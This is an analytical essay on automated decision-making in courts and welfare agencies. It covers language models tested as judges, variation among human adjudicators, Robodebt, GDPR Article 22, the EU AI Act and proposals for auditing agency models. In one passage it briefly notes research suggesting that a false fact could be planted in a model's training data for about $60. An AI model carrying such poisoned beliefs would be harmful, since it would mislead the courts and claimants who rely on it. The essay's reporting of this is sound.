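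A judge can ignore a poor match on the screen, but if the same match sends an alert to a superior, the judge may have to justify the draft. Chinese court leaders supervised their colleagues' decisions long before they had this software, so the alerts strengthened an existing hierarchy. Such alerts would probably matter less to an American federal judge with life tenure.

Treating similar cases alike is a reasonable aim, and an alert may expose a judge who took a bribe. But it may equally discourage a judge who has found a mistake in the usual approach. The Rotterdam judges who departed from the highest court's rule on childcare benefits would probably have triggered an alert each time, although that court later agreed with them. If judges had followed the usual rule to avoid alerts, the database would have gained more judgments applying it, and any later departure would have looked even more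 unusual.

### Language models as judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested a language model replacing a judge altogether. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal's four versions varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic, which should have been legally irrelevant, and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

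Sympathy for the defendant had influenced the judges, but law students in the same experiment had followed precedent. Like the students, GPT-4o followed precedent, and Posner and Saran could not get it to behave more like the judges by changing its instructions. In the journal version, Posner and Saran (2026) call GPT-4o "a competent judge who applies precedent correctly".

Only about eight judges decided each version of the case, so the human side of the comparison is weak, and few American judges ever hear a war crimes appeal. The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used the more ordinary problem of deciding which of two places' laws should govern a dispute. GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the federal judges who had faced the problem in an earlier experiment followed it in 52 per cent of cases.

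Sympathy did not influence the judges in that experiment. Some of their departures were simply errors of fact or law, as Posner acknowledged in an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The model was plainly the better judge for a routine question with a fairly clear legal answer.

Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them as judges. A model learns from the "official story" in published opinions, which may leave out what influenced the judge. The reasons a model gives may also not be what produced its answer. This last objection applies to judges too, since a judge influenced by sympathy would be unlikely to say so in the opinion.

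Models look much less reliable on some other legal questions. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* described a test with more than 800,000 queries, in which models gave inconsistent answers over time and reflected arbitrary design choices. She also cited research suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60. Lawfare raises the concern that judges who rely on a model to interpret the law give private companies influence for which they are not accountable.

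The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can apply a clear rule correctly every time and still give unstable answers about an ambiguous word. Better models may fix the instability, but they would not by themselves answer the objection in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that supporters have not explained what makes a model's output a legitimate interpretation of the law.

American judges mostly use AI for more modest tasks. Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* reports that, of 112 federal judges surveyed, 30 per cent had used it for legal research and 15.5 per cent to review documents. Only 5.4 per cent used a specialist legal tool every day. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this in an opinion. Posner expects other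 judges to rely on AI less openly.

Secret use would weaken adjudication in Fuller's sense, because a party cannot answer an argument that the judge got from a chatbot and never mentioned. Judges who use AI openly could use it for much more than research. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a model of judging in which AI helps write the judgment while the judge keeps final control and responsibility. But judges sometimes discover a flaw in their reasoning only when they try to write it down, and a judge who starts from a fluent draft may never find the flaw.

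Posner's experiments cannot show how serious this is, because the models decided alone and no judge received their drafts. *Man and Machine* also identifies large gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice.

### Codified and equitable justice

Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman warned in 2019 that AI would push courts towards "codified justice", which values standard rules and uniform results. Equitable justice also uses general rules, but it allows exceptions for particular people and lets the rules develop as new cases expose their faults. A judge who cancels Ana's speeding fine because her son could not breathe is practising equitable justice.

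They also worry that AI could change what courts and the public expect from judgments. AI makes decisions faster, cheaper and more uniform, and these gains are easy to measure. Courts that adopt it may come to value these gains more, and the public may start to see exceptions as favouritism. Each change would make the next AI system easier to justify. The Chinese alerts fit this prediction because they flag an unusual judgment as a possible error before anyone has considered the reasons for it.

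Posner and Saran's results also seem to fit, but they are weaker support because GPT-4o ignored sympathy in a case where the law required judges to ignore it. A proper test of equitable justice would use a law that requires judges to consider hardship, and check whether the model recognises an unlisted kind of hardship and gives it the right weight.

### When does an official have real control?

Advice can also improve judgment. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation in which using an algorithm to decide who stays in jail before trial could reduce crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people. There was no such gain in Virginia when real judges used a score, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such simulations overestimate judges' errors by counting deliberate leniency as bad prediction. The hotline in Allegheny County is a better model of how advice might help, because its staff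 could check the software's score and their own information against each other.

To check software's advice, officials first need enough time to look at the case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research suggesting that people rely on software too much when tasks are complex and time is short. An agency that uses automation to double each caseworker's caseload may therefore weaken the human check it promised.

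Having time to review a score helps little unless the official also has information that the software lacked. An official who sees only the score and the form it was calculated from can check the arithmetic but will seldom discover that the form was wrong. It also helps to know what the score left out, so that the official does not count the same fact twice or assume that the score already reflects a child's illness.

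Officials also need the authority to overrule the software, which Australia's aged-care assessors mostly lost. They must be able to change the result itself, not only the inputs. Otherwise, an official who thinks the result is wrong may have to enter false data to change it, as Colorado's caseworkers did.

Finally, officials should not be penalized for disagreeing with the software. Even needing a supervisor's signature or filling out an extra form can be a penalty when an official has forty more cases to finish that day. Some duty to explain is useful, because earlier research found that people follow software less blindly when they have to answer to others for their decisions. But if officials have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Virginia's judges did not face that pressure, because they could accept or reject a recommendation for an alternative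 to prison without justifying either choice in writing. They rejected more than half of these recommendations.

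## Is automated administration worse than the human administration it replaces?

An official's power to overrule software is useful only if the official decides well. Robodebt and MiDAS were wrong so often that almost any office would have done better, but their failures don't show how well human offices usually perform. Researchers have measured how well officials decide claims in three large American systems, covering asylum, disability and veterans' benefits, and found that they perform poorly.

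### Asylum and disability judges

An asylum seeker in an American immigration court gets whichever judge a clerk assigns, so over hundreds of cases the judges in one court should see a similar mix of people. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges in *Refugee Roulette*. In Miami, a Colombian had a 5 per cent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building. These were extremes, but half of Miami's judges granted Colombians asylum at less than half or more than one and a half times the court's average rate.

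Asylum officers, who decide many claims before a judge sees them, differed too. In one regional office, some officers accepted no Chinese applicants and others accepted up to 68 per cent. Differences between cities are weaker evidence. San Francisco's judges granted asylum in 54 per cent of cases and Atlanta's in 12 per cent, but Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando* points out that the cities may have had different mixes of refugees.

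Social Security disability judges also vary widely. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in the 2023 fiscal year. On average they allowed 57 per cent of claims, but the strictest allowed 6 per cent and the most generous 95 per cent. In one office, a judge who allowed 91 per cent worked alongside one who allowed 21 per cent. Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics* gives a similar range for the year to July 2026, from 8.6 to 98.2 per cent, though it includes judges with as few as 50 decisions.

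The Inspector General's staff interviewed 27 employees, who mentioned local health care, local industry and judges' different readings of the evidence. Health care and industry cannot explain much of the gap within one office, because the agency assigns cases there in rotation. The Inspector General also noted that the agency's Appeals Council agreed with most of the extreme judges in over 70 per cent of the decisions it reviewed. But the Council checks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error. One file can contain enough evidence for either result, so the Council could agree with both a strict judge and a generous one.

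The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that a typical claimant's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, even after it adjusted for differences between claimants, judges and offices (quoted in Biggs, 2018). The differences had narrowed between 2007 and 2015, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, and the auditors linked this to better training and quality checks.

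Judges can also become more alike without becoming more accurate. In June 2026, immigration judges denied 94 per cent of asylum claims, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), which leaves little room for differences between them. Many judges were new, but of 130 judges who had decided asylum cases every year since 2021, three-quarters now denied a larger share, and the average increase was 33 percentage points. Unless the claims had become much weaker or the law much stricter, these judges must have decided many cases wrongly in one period or the other.

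### Quality review for veterans' appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which mostly hears disputes about disability compensation, had a team of lawyers check a random 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions and write to the judge about any legal error. Because the selection was random, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, could fairly compare checked and unchecked decisions, using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the Board had to reconsider a case.

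The Board told Congress that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. But when its reviewers had found no error and the veteran appealed anyway, the case was sent back nearly three-quarters of the time, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford institute SIEPR. That figure is hard to reconcile with 91 per cent accuracy, though it is not the Board's error rate. Veterans with weak decisions were probably more likely to appeal, and a case can be sent back because the judge explained the decision badly.

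The reviewers defined error very leniently. A stricter definition would have led to more corrections but lowered the accuracy figure that the Board published. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. David Ames had run the review office. An agency that tests its own software has the same reason to choose an easy test.

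### Waiting for a human decision

American immigration courts completed a record of nearly 974,000 cases in the 2026 fiscal year and have cut their backlog by more than 678,000 since January 2025, according to EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs them. *Immigration Court Backlog Falls Below 3.5 Million* (Welborn, 2026) reports that just under 3.5 million cases were still waiting in August. Some of the delay has moved to appeals. Soto (2026), in *Surge in U.S. Immigration Backlog*, reports that pending appeals rose 61 per cent during the year, to 325,774. The appeal board completed nearly 46,400 appeals in its most productive year in two decades. At that pace, the queue would take seven years to clear.

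A human hearing can also lose much of its value when it is rushed. The Associated Press's *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026) describes packed courtrooms and shorter notice. In the veterans' system, the number of pending second reviews of claims has doubled since President Trump took office, according to NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*.

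The Social Security Administration says it cut the average wait for a first disability decision by 40 days, or 17 per cent, between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years, which implies a fall from about 235 days to 195 (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026)). The agency credits its "digital-first strategy", which includes software that can fetch a claimant's structured medical records within minutes (Robles (2026), *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*). This can save a claimant weeks of waiting and still leave the decision to a person.

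### Coglianese's case for automation

The legal scholar Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, imagines a system that would import a claimant's medical records, estimate the probability that the person qualifies for a benefit, and grant it if the probability passed a threshold. He argues that existing American law could accommodate such a system and that it might serve the law's purposes better than officials do.

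He points out that courts have never required agencies to explain completely how they reached a result. An inspector can penalise a food company for storing meat too warm without explaining how a thermometer works, as long as the thermometer is accurate. Similarly, an agency could describe what its algorithm was designed to do and show that its results were at least as good as the existing process's. In a 1983 case about nuclear power, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of statutes, so it did not remove this kind of deference.

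The thermometer comparison works less well for disability. An inspector can check one thermometer against another, but an agency has to check disability software against past decisions by judges who disagreed widely. Software that matched those decisions perfectly on average could still be wrong about who deserved the benefit. The agency would need a better standard, such as having several experts decide each test case independently.

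Coglianese also thinks algorithms could be more faithful to the legislature. In an agency with thousands of officials, some shirk and some follow their own preferences. An algorithm optimizes for the objective its designers gave it, and they have to state that objective precisely enough to express it mathematically. He expects this to pressure legislatures to be clearer about what they want.

A statute that defines disability does not specify how many wrong refusals are acceptable to avoid one wrong grant. Someone at the agency or its supplier has to choose that number, and the choice serves democracy only if outsiders can see it and object. Calo and Citron doubt that an algorithm's objective is anything like the guidance the Constitution requires Congress to give officials.

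His premise about accuracy is the easiest to accept in some fields. The Department of Veterans Affairs adopted software to identify veterans at high risk of suicide because it did so better than experienced psychiatrists. One of the department's psychiatrists said trained experts were "no good at it". Such predictions are much easier to test than judgments about who counts as disabled, because later events can show whether a prediction was right.

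His argument applies only to responsible automation, in which the agency considers the main design choices and tests the system properly. That condition is hard to meet, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals shows. Its lawyers checked decisions and still produced a misleading accuracy figure.

### Sunstein on noise

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, bases his defence on the differences between deciders. In *Noise* (2021), he, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony use that word for unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. They separate it from bias, the average error in one direction:

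mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a disabled man needs 20 hours of home care a week. Half the assessors would give him 10 hours and the other half 30. Their average is right, so the bias is zero, but the noise (the standard deviation of their decisions) is 10 hours and the mean squared error is 100. A program that always gives him 14 hours has a bias of 6 hours, no noise and a mean squared error of 36. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein argues that algorithms eliminate noise, and therefore reduce error and unequal treatment. He accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its data reflect it.

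The formula gives the same weight to ten hours too many as to ten too few, but for somebody who cannot get out of bed alone, too few is worse. If only missing hours count, the assessors leave the man short by 5 hours on average and the program leaves him short by 6, so the program is slightly worse by that measure. Whether removing noise helps therefore depends on which errors matter, and an agency with a tight budget may disagree with the man about that.

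A fixed program gives identical files identical results, though a language model may not. People also disagree about how much variation is unwanted. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky thinks people may sometimes have to live with inconsistent asylum decisions and warns against drastic remedies. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag recommended better training and a more independent appeal body rather than quotas.

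### Calo and Citron's reply

Calo and Citron object that Coglianese tests automation against legal rules but overlooks why agencies have power. Agencies are supposed to have expertise and to respond more quickly and flexibly than a legislature can. An agency gives up both advantages when it buys a system its staff can neither explain nor adjust. Congress could then hire the software company itself, they write, since a "Congress of machines has no need for a middle person".

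Critics of automated administration draw their evidence mainly from lawsuits like those in Arkansas, Idaho and Houston. They acknowledge that the systems in these cases may be the worst ones, although these may also be the few that somebody managed to expose. Most were state systems, not federal ones. The lawsuits also tested the software against legal requirements more than against the people it replaced. Arkansas officials had said that a computer would not play favourites as nurses might, but the court's ruling concerned public notice and did not establish whether the nurses had been consistent.

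Calo and Citron blame much of the rush to automate on legislatures that underfunded agencies. They would keep both the agencies and the technology, but would have agencies adopt software only where it adds to their expertise or flexibility. They give the example of a system in Charlotte, North Carolina, that helped police commanders identify officers who might use excessive force. The system helped supervisors intervene earlier and did not decide anyone's rights.

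Coglianese mostly describes what a careful agency could build, while Calo and Citron mostly describe what hurried agencies bought. Neither account shows whether a typical agency would be careful.

### One refused claim and four standards

People who call automated administration better or worse may be judging it by different standards. One is accuracy, which means that a decision matches the facts and the law. Another is consistency, which means that similar people get similar results. A third is Fuller's requirement that the decider must consider the affected person's case, and a fourth is that somebody answers for the decision, as judged by Bovens's test of accountability.

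In a hypothetical case, Rosa, a 56-year-old warehouse worker with chronic pain, claims a disability benefit. Her country has replaced its hearing judges with a program that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of being disabled is below 50 per cent. Rosa's estimate is 46 per cent. Her scans are normal, and there is no record in her medical files that she tried two desk jobs and had to leave both because she could not sit for long.

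| Standard | The former judges | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right in 80% of cases | Right in 90% of cases |
| Consistency | Two judges with the same file agree 68% of the time | The same file always gets the same result |
| Being heard | Rosa tells the judge about both jobs, and the judge must respond | A telephone adviser listens but cannot change anything |
| Somebody who answers | The judge signs the reasons, and an appeal body can question them | The agency and the supplier each say the other chose 50% |

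(The 68 per cent assumes that judges make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, 0.8 × 0.8, or both are wrong, 0.2 × 0.2.)

Across 10,000 claims, the program makes 1,000 fewer mistakes. Someone who did not know which illness they would have could reasonably prefer it, and the refusal of Rosa's claim may even be correct. But she cannot tell anyone with power over the decision about the desk jobs, and no one will defend the choice of 50 per cent rather than 45. A hearing could also have made her result more accurate, because it would have produced a fact missing from the records.

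A human decision-maker does not guarantee that the last two standards are met either. Carmen Campbell had a hearing, but the judge never asked how much she could lift. The fairest comparison is between automated administration and hearings as agencies actually run them, including the rushed ones.

### Do people value a hearing whatever the result?

Psychologists have tried to find out whether people want a hearing only because it might help them win. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set work goals for 179 students. Some could give their opinion before the experimenters set the goal, some only afterwards, and some never. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to affect the goal still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

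In another study that year, Lind and colleagues interviewed people who had been in personal injury lawsuits. These litigants tended to rate trials and arbitration hearings as fairer than settlements their lawyers had negotiated, although settlements are usually cheaper and less formal. Unlike the experiment with students, this study involved real disputes, but the litigants had not been randomly assigned to a procedure.

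Listening alone satisfies people only up to a point. In experiments from the late 1970s, Robert Folger and colleagues found that a chance to speak could make people more resentful if the result stayed bad and others agreed that it was unfair. An agency that asks for comments and never acts on them may get the same reaction.

The main American legal test for hearings gives little weight to any of this. Since 1976, courts have weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Coglianese concedes that software could pass this test easily and still leave people without empathy. He suggests that courts could develop a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision, which might preserve human mistakes too. Agencies could use the time that automation saves to let staff talk to people.

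The 1990 experiment suggests that this would make people feel they were treated better. It would not help Rosa much, because even a kind telephone adviser cannot change the result.

It is less certain that the listener must be human. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to judge the fairness of imagined cases. They generally rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. The gap came more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that it could not understand the person's point of view. But the participants were reading about strangers, and they may feel differently when a machine refuses their own claim.

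### Which objections would better AI remove?

Calo and Citron's complaint about inflexible software applies less as AI improves. A language-model agent could ask Rosa why she stopped working and consider the desk jobs even though no form had a box for them. When the law changed, an agency could update the agent's instructions in plain language without waiting two years for a programmer.

Their complaint that nobody can explain the system is also weaker, because an agent could tell Rosa which facts counted against her and what evidence would change the result. Its explanation might not give the real cause, but officials could test it by removing the desk jobs from her file and running the case again, which they could not do with a judge who had already read about those jobs.

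More capable software makes it harder to justify an agency's power by its expertise. If officials rely on a supplier's model for knowledge they lack, the agency's own expertise is no longer a good reason for giving it power. Calo and Citron accept in principle that officials could become expert in testing and directing the model, but they are sceptical after two decades in which agencies have failed to do so.

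Better AI also would not stop an agency from using software to hide a policy choice. Calo and Citron write that if a state wants to cut home care, it should say so instead of hiding the cut in an automated system. A very capable model would carry out the hidden cut more smoothly and could politely explain each reduction to the person losing care.

It also wouldn't provide anyone to answer for the decision. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that accountability depends on people who respond to penalties, since officials care about their jobs, their promotions and staying out of prison. A conversation with software that explains its decisions therefore can't replace an official who can be penalised. But they think gaps in responsibility come from how people design institutions, not from AI itself. Rosa's agency could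 have named an official who had to defend the 50 per cent threshold.

Schmitz and Bryson also worry about losing the variation that Sunstein wants to remove. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that an agency benefits from officials with different moral outlooks, because some will question a bad instruction or report it. Widespread use of similar AI systems could reduce those differences, no matter how accurate the systems were. The variation that gave two Colombians in Miami such different chances may also make it harder for a government to misuse the whole agency at once.

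The immigration courts suggest that this protection is real but modest. Most long-serving judges became stricter as policy changed, but 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs in two fiscal years, and TRAC could count them. If one model decided every asylum claim, officials could raise the denial rate by changing its instructions, without any judge having to leave.

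## What rules could keep automated administration answerable?

A rule can give people rights against an automated decision, require an agency to test and explain its software, or let an outside body deal with faults in the whole system. Each kind of rule addresses a different problem. A right to a human reviewer might help Rosa, whose file omitted her two failed desk jobs, but it does little about a program that makes the same mistake in thousands of other files. Testing might uncover that mistake without giving Rosa anyone to talk to.

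### Europe's right against fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. It allows exceptions if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. A company that relies on consent or a contract must let the customer have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

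Governments mostly rely on authorising laws to automate decisions, so legislatures largely decide how much protection people get from government agencies. Dutch law, for example, lets agencies automate decisions they need to make for a public task, as long as they don't use profiling. This allows them to automate traffic fines and child benefit decisions.

The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA* (2023) made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each result. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay, and a lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. The case concerned a private loan, but the same reasoning could cover a fraud score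 that officials almost always follow.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Wisconsin's highest court, by contrast, had let a company keep the weights in Eric Loomis's risk score secret even from the judges.

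In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that member states had left the change out of an early compromise draft. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the EU institutions still had to negotiate with each other, so the original Article 22 remained in force.

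Britain loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now generally let software make significant decisions alone, provided they tell the person and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and these would cover most disability claims. Like Ana's fixed speeding notice, the Act puts the hearing after the decision and gives it only to people who ask. If people ask as rarely as they appealed their Robodebt debts, most mistakes will go uncorrected.

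### Huq's alternative to a human decision

Aziz Huq, an American law professor, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there should be no general right to a human decision. He considers several justifications, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, and the state's duty to consider each person individually. In his view, none of them supports a right covering every field. The asylum and disability figures support him on accuracy, since outcomes there depend partly on who happens to decide the case.

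Huq would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a program is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. Of the people it gives a 70 per cent chance of qualifying, about 70 per cent qualify. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

Calibration alone would not have helped Rosa. If her program was perfectly calibrated, 46 of every 100 people with the same 46 per cent estimate were entitled to the benefit, and it refused them all. A right to calibration would therefore need to come with a way to add facts the program did not have.

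Rosa also could not prove bad calibration from her own file. She would need results for thousands of other claimants, which only the agency holds. Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng have proposed a body that would both review individual cases and continually check that a system works as intended. Carney thinks this may be the most effective mechanism proposed so far. Such checks require agencies to keep the right records.

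### Duties to test, explain and disclose

Several governments now place duties on the agency itself, whether or not anybody complains. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rules | Software they cover | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI that authorities use to decide on essential benefits, among other high-risk uses | Suppliers test and document it. Public bodies assess its effect on rights, have trained staff oversee it and tell the people affected | Duties for benefits systems start on 2 December 2027 |
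| US memorandum M-25-21 | "High-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects | Agencies test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal | In force within the executive branch |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Software that makes or assists federal decisions, including fixed-rule programs | Departments score its likely impact from I to IV and publish the assessment. At levels III and IV, a person makes the final decision | In force since 2019 |
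| Australia's Privacy Act | Programs that use personal information to make, or substantially help make, significant decisions | Agencies and companies disclose this use in their privacy policies | Starts on 10 December 2026 |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply in August 2026. In May, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new timetable, which SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as part of an effort to simplify the Act. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, is now 2 August 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, the agreement also covered when organisations must start telling people that high-risk AI is being used on them.

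The AI Act's definition of AI is a bigger weakness for welfare claimants, because it excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A European program that averaged income as Robodebt did would probably fall outside the Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply. Canada's directive is better designed here because its rules depend on how the software affects people, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

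The American memorandum, issued in April 2025, directs agencies to "accelerate" their use of AI and sets minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. Caputo cites a government inventory, updated in April 2026, that lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies had classed 445 of these as high-impact. The totals do not show whether agencies complied with the safeguards, because they omit how many of the 445 systems passed a test before use and whether anyone won an appeal against one. Because the memorandum is an instruction from the White House to agencies, a person refused a benefit would normally struggle to enforce it in court.

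Canadian departments fill in the impact questionnaire themselves, and enforcement stays inside the government. A more basic problem is that sorting systems by risk can miss small errors that add up. Carney points to the Australian department that assigned people's earnings to the wrong fortnights. Each error was small, so a questionnaire might have scored the software as low-risk, but it produced at least 100,000 wrong payments, and the errors in some people's payments built up for years. Carney thinks risk levels have no place in welfare and that regulators should look at harm, including stress and loss of control. That probably goes too far, because a regulator with a limited budget has to choose which systems to examine first, and it could count the number of people affected as part of the risk.

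Australia's new duty would not have exposed Robodebt either. A privacy policy has to disclose that a program is in use, but Carney notes that it need not explain how the program works. By March 2018, anyone interested in the subject knew that the department was using crude automation, but even the lawyers who challenged the scheme in the Federal Court did not know its exact method. Federal agencies already had to publish statements about their use of AI, and researchers who checked in February 2026 found patchy compliance.

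The Robodebt Royal Commission had asked for much more, including algorithms that outside experts could examine and a body to audit automated decisions. In July 2026, the government promised a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies but gave little detail. Carney thinks transparency in welfare should have no exceptions, even for a supplier's trade secrets. If no company will sell on those terms, he writes, the government should build its own software, even at a higher price.

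### Can a tribunal repair a whole system?

The Australian tribunal that made about 210 rulings against Robodebt debts had no formal way to issue a wider warning based on them. Since 2024, the president of its successor has had to tell ministers, agencies and an advisory body called the Administrative Review Council about systemic problems that appear in its cases. The agency then has three months to report to the Council on what it has done, and the Council must publish the referral and the response in its annual report. The new tribunal can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings most other members must consider.

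The tribunal first used this power in December 2024, four months after its ruling about the wrong fortnights. The following March, the Council decided not to hold an inquiry. The Federal Court then read the law differently from the tribunal, and the High Court upheld its result in 2026. Meanwhile, Parliament dealt with the past errors through retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme. The referral quickly drew attention to the problem but did not settle it. The tribunal also never detected the unlawful cancellations of unemployment payments.

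The tribunal also publishes a limited number of decisions. It finished 4,358 social security cases in its first eight and a half months, and by July 2025 it had published 104 decisions in that area. That may be enough if the 104 include every important ruling, but outsiders have to trust the tribunal to choose them well.

Carney tested these reforms against an imagined scheme identical to Robodebt except that it was legal, and against another that used machine learning or a language model. He asked whether people would discover how the program worked, whether they could get their own decisions reviewed, whether one person's successful challenge would lead to corrections for everybody, and whether the government would fix a fault once it became public.

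He found the answers worrying. People would probably learn that the department was using software but not how it worked, especially if the details were in cabinet documents, which remain exempt from freedom of information requests. Those who appealed would get better treatment than Robodebt's victims, since the tribunal can now publish a ruling that the department would rather keep private. But appealing takes about as much effort as it did then, so few people would reach the tribunal. If one of them won, the tribunal could report the problem, and the agency would have to reply within three months but would not have to change anything.

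Carney expects little from consulting users in advance. When a government hopes to save billions, it prepares the measure in secret for the budget. Consultation could realistically start only after the announcement, during a trial, and the finance department would have to accept that the savings might shrink.

Australia has since come close to running this test. Critics of its aged-care funding tool complain more that its results can be wrong than that it is illegal. The Ombudsman found the tool's administration unreasonable less than a year after the department limited overrides, without waiting for a test case. That was a much better performance than on Robodebt. But the government refused to restore the override, as Carney's answer to his last question would predict. Carney wants a regulator that can enforce its findings and act without waiting for complaints. Such a regulator could still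 face a government that wants the savings and a legislature willing to change the law on the government's behalf.

### Caputo's way out of the trap

Caputo is more hopeful, because he thinks AI could make agencies easier to check as well as more capable. A government with complicated problems needs experts, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for judges, legislators and the public to tell whether it is right. Demanding more records and procedures slows the agency down and makes it even harder to follow, while simplifying the agency may leave it unable to do its job. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap".

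One of Caputo's examples is a recent change to the American limit on fine-particle air pollution. Changing that one number took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation was 200 pages long. Caputo thinks the Supreme Court's recent decisions limiting agencies address the right problem but make government less capable.

His proposal starts with a file, called a Model and System Dossier, on each AI system that an agency relies on to decide cases or make rules. It would record what the system does and whether a person checks its output, where the data came from, how it performed for different groups, and what happened when testers tried to make it fail. It would also name the officials responsible, list every change, and explain anything the supplier refuses to disclose. A program that sorts incoming post would need much less paperwork than one that refuses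 disability claims. The file would become part of the official record of a decision, so somebody challenging the decision in court could use it.

Each time an agency materially changes a model, it would also have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effect. To decide whether a change is material, Caputo suggests asking whether it affects how many people succeed, which facts drive the results, how different groups fare, or the basic design of the system. If the update in practice amends the rule that the agency applies, the agency should follow the ordinary rule-making process. This would address the problem Citron found in Colorado, where programmers changed the law without telling anyone.

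Finally, courts would practise "deference to audit". A judge would ask whether the agency had tested, documented and monitored the model to a set standard and whether an independent auditor had confirmed this, but would not ask whether the model's reasoning was correct. If the agency had met these conditions, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, and a challenger would need evidence of a specific flaw. An agency that skipped the audit would face a more sceptical judge. This is an academic proposal, and Congress or the courts would have to adopt much of it.

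### A carer's claim under Caputo's rules

Suppose a country adopts these rules and uses a language model to decide 200,000 claims a year for a carer's benefit. The agency keeps 2,000 old claims as a test set. In March, its supplier replaces the model, and the agency runs both versions on the test set.

| Result on the 2,000 test claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Old model approves | 1,240 (62%) |
| New model approves | 1,220 (61%) |
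| Old model refuses, new model approves | 140 |
| Old model approves, new model refuses | 160 |
| Newly refused claims in which the carer looks after someone with a mental illness | 110 |

The new model gives 300 people in the test set a different answer, and most of those it newly refuses belong to one group of carers. The approval rate drops by only one percentage point, so an agency that looked at nothing else might call the change immaterial. If the test set is typical, the new model would refuse about 11,000 of these carers a year whom the old one would have approved. The agency would have to announce this, and might well decide not to install the new model.

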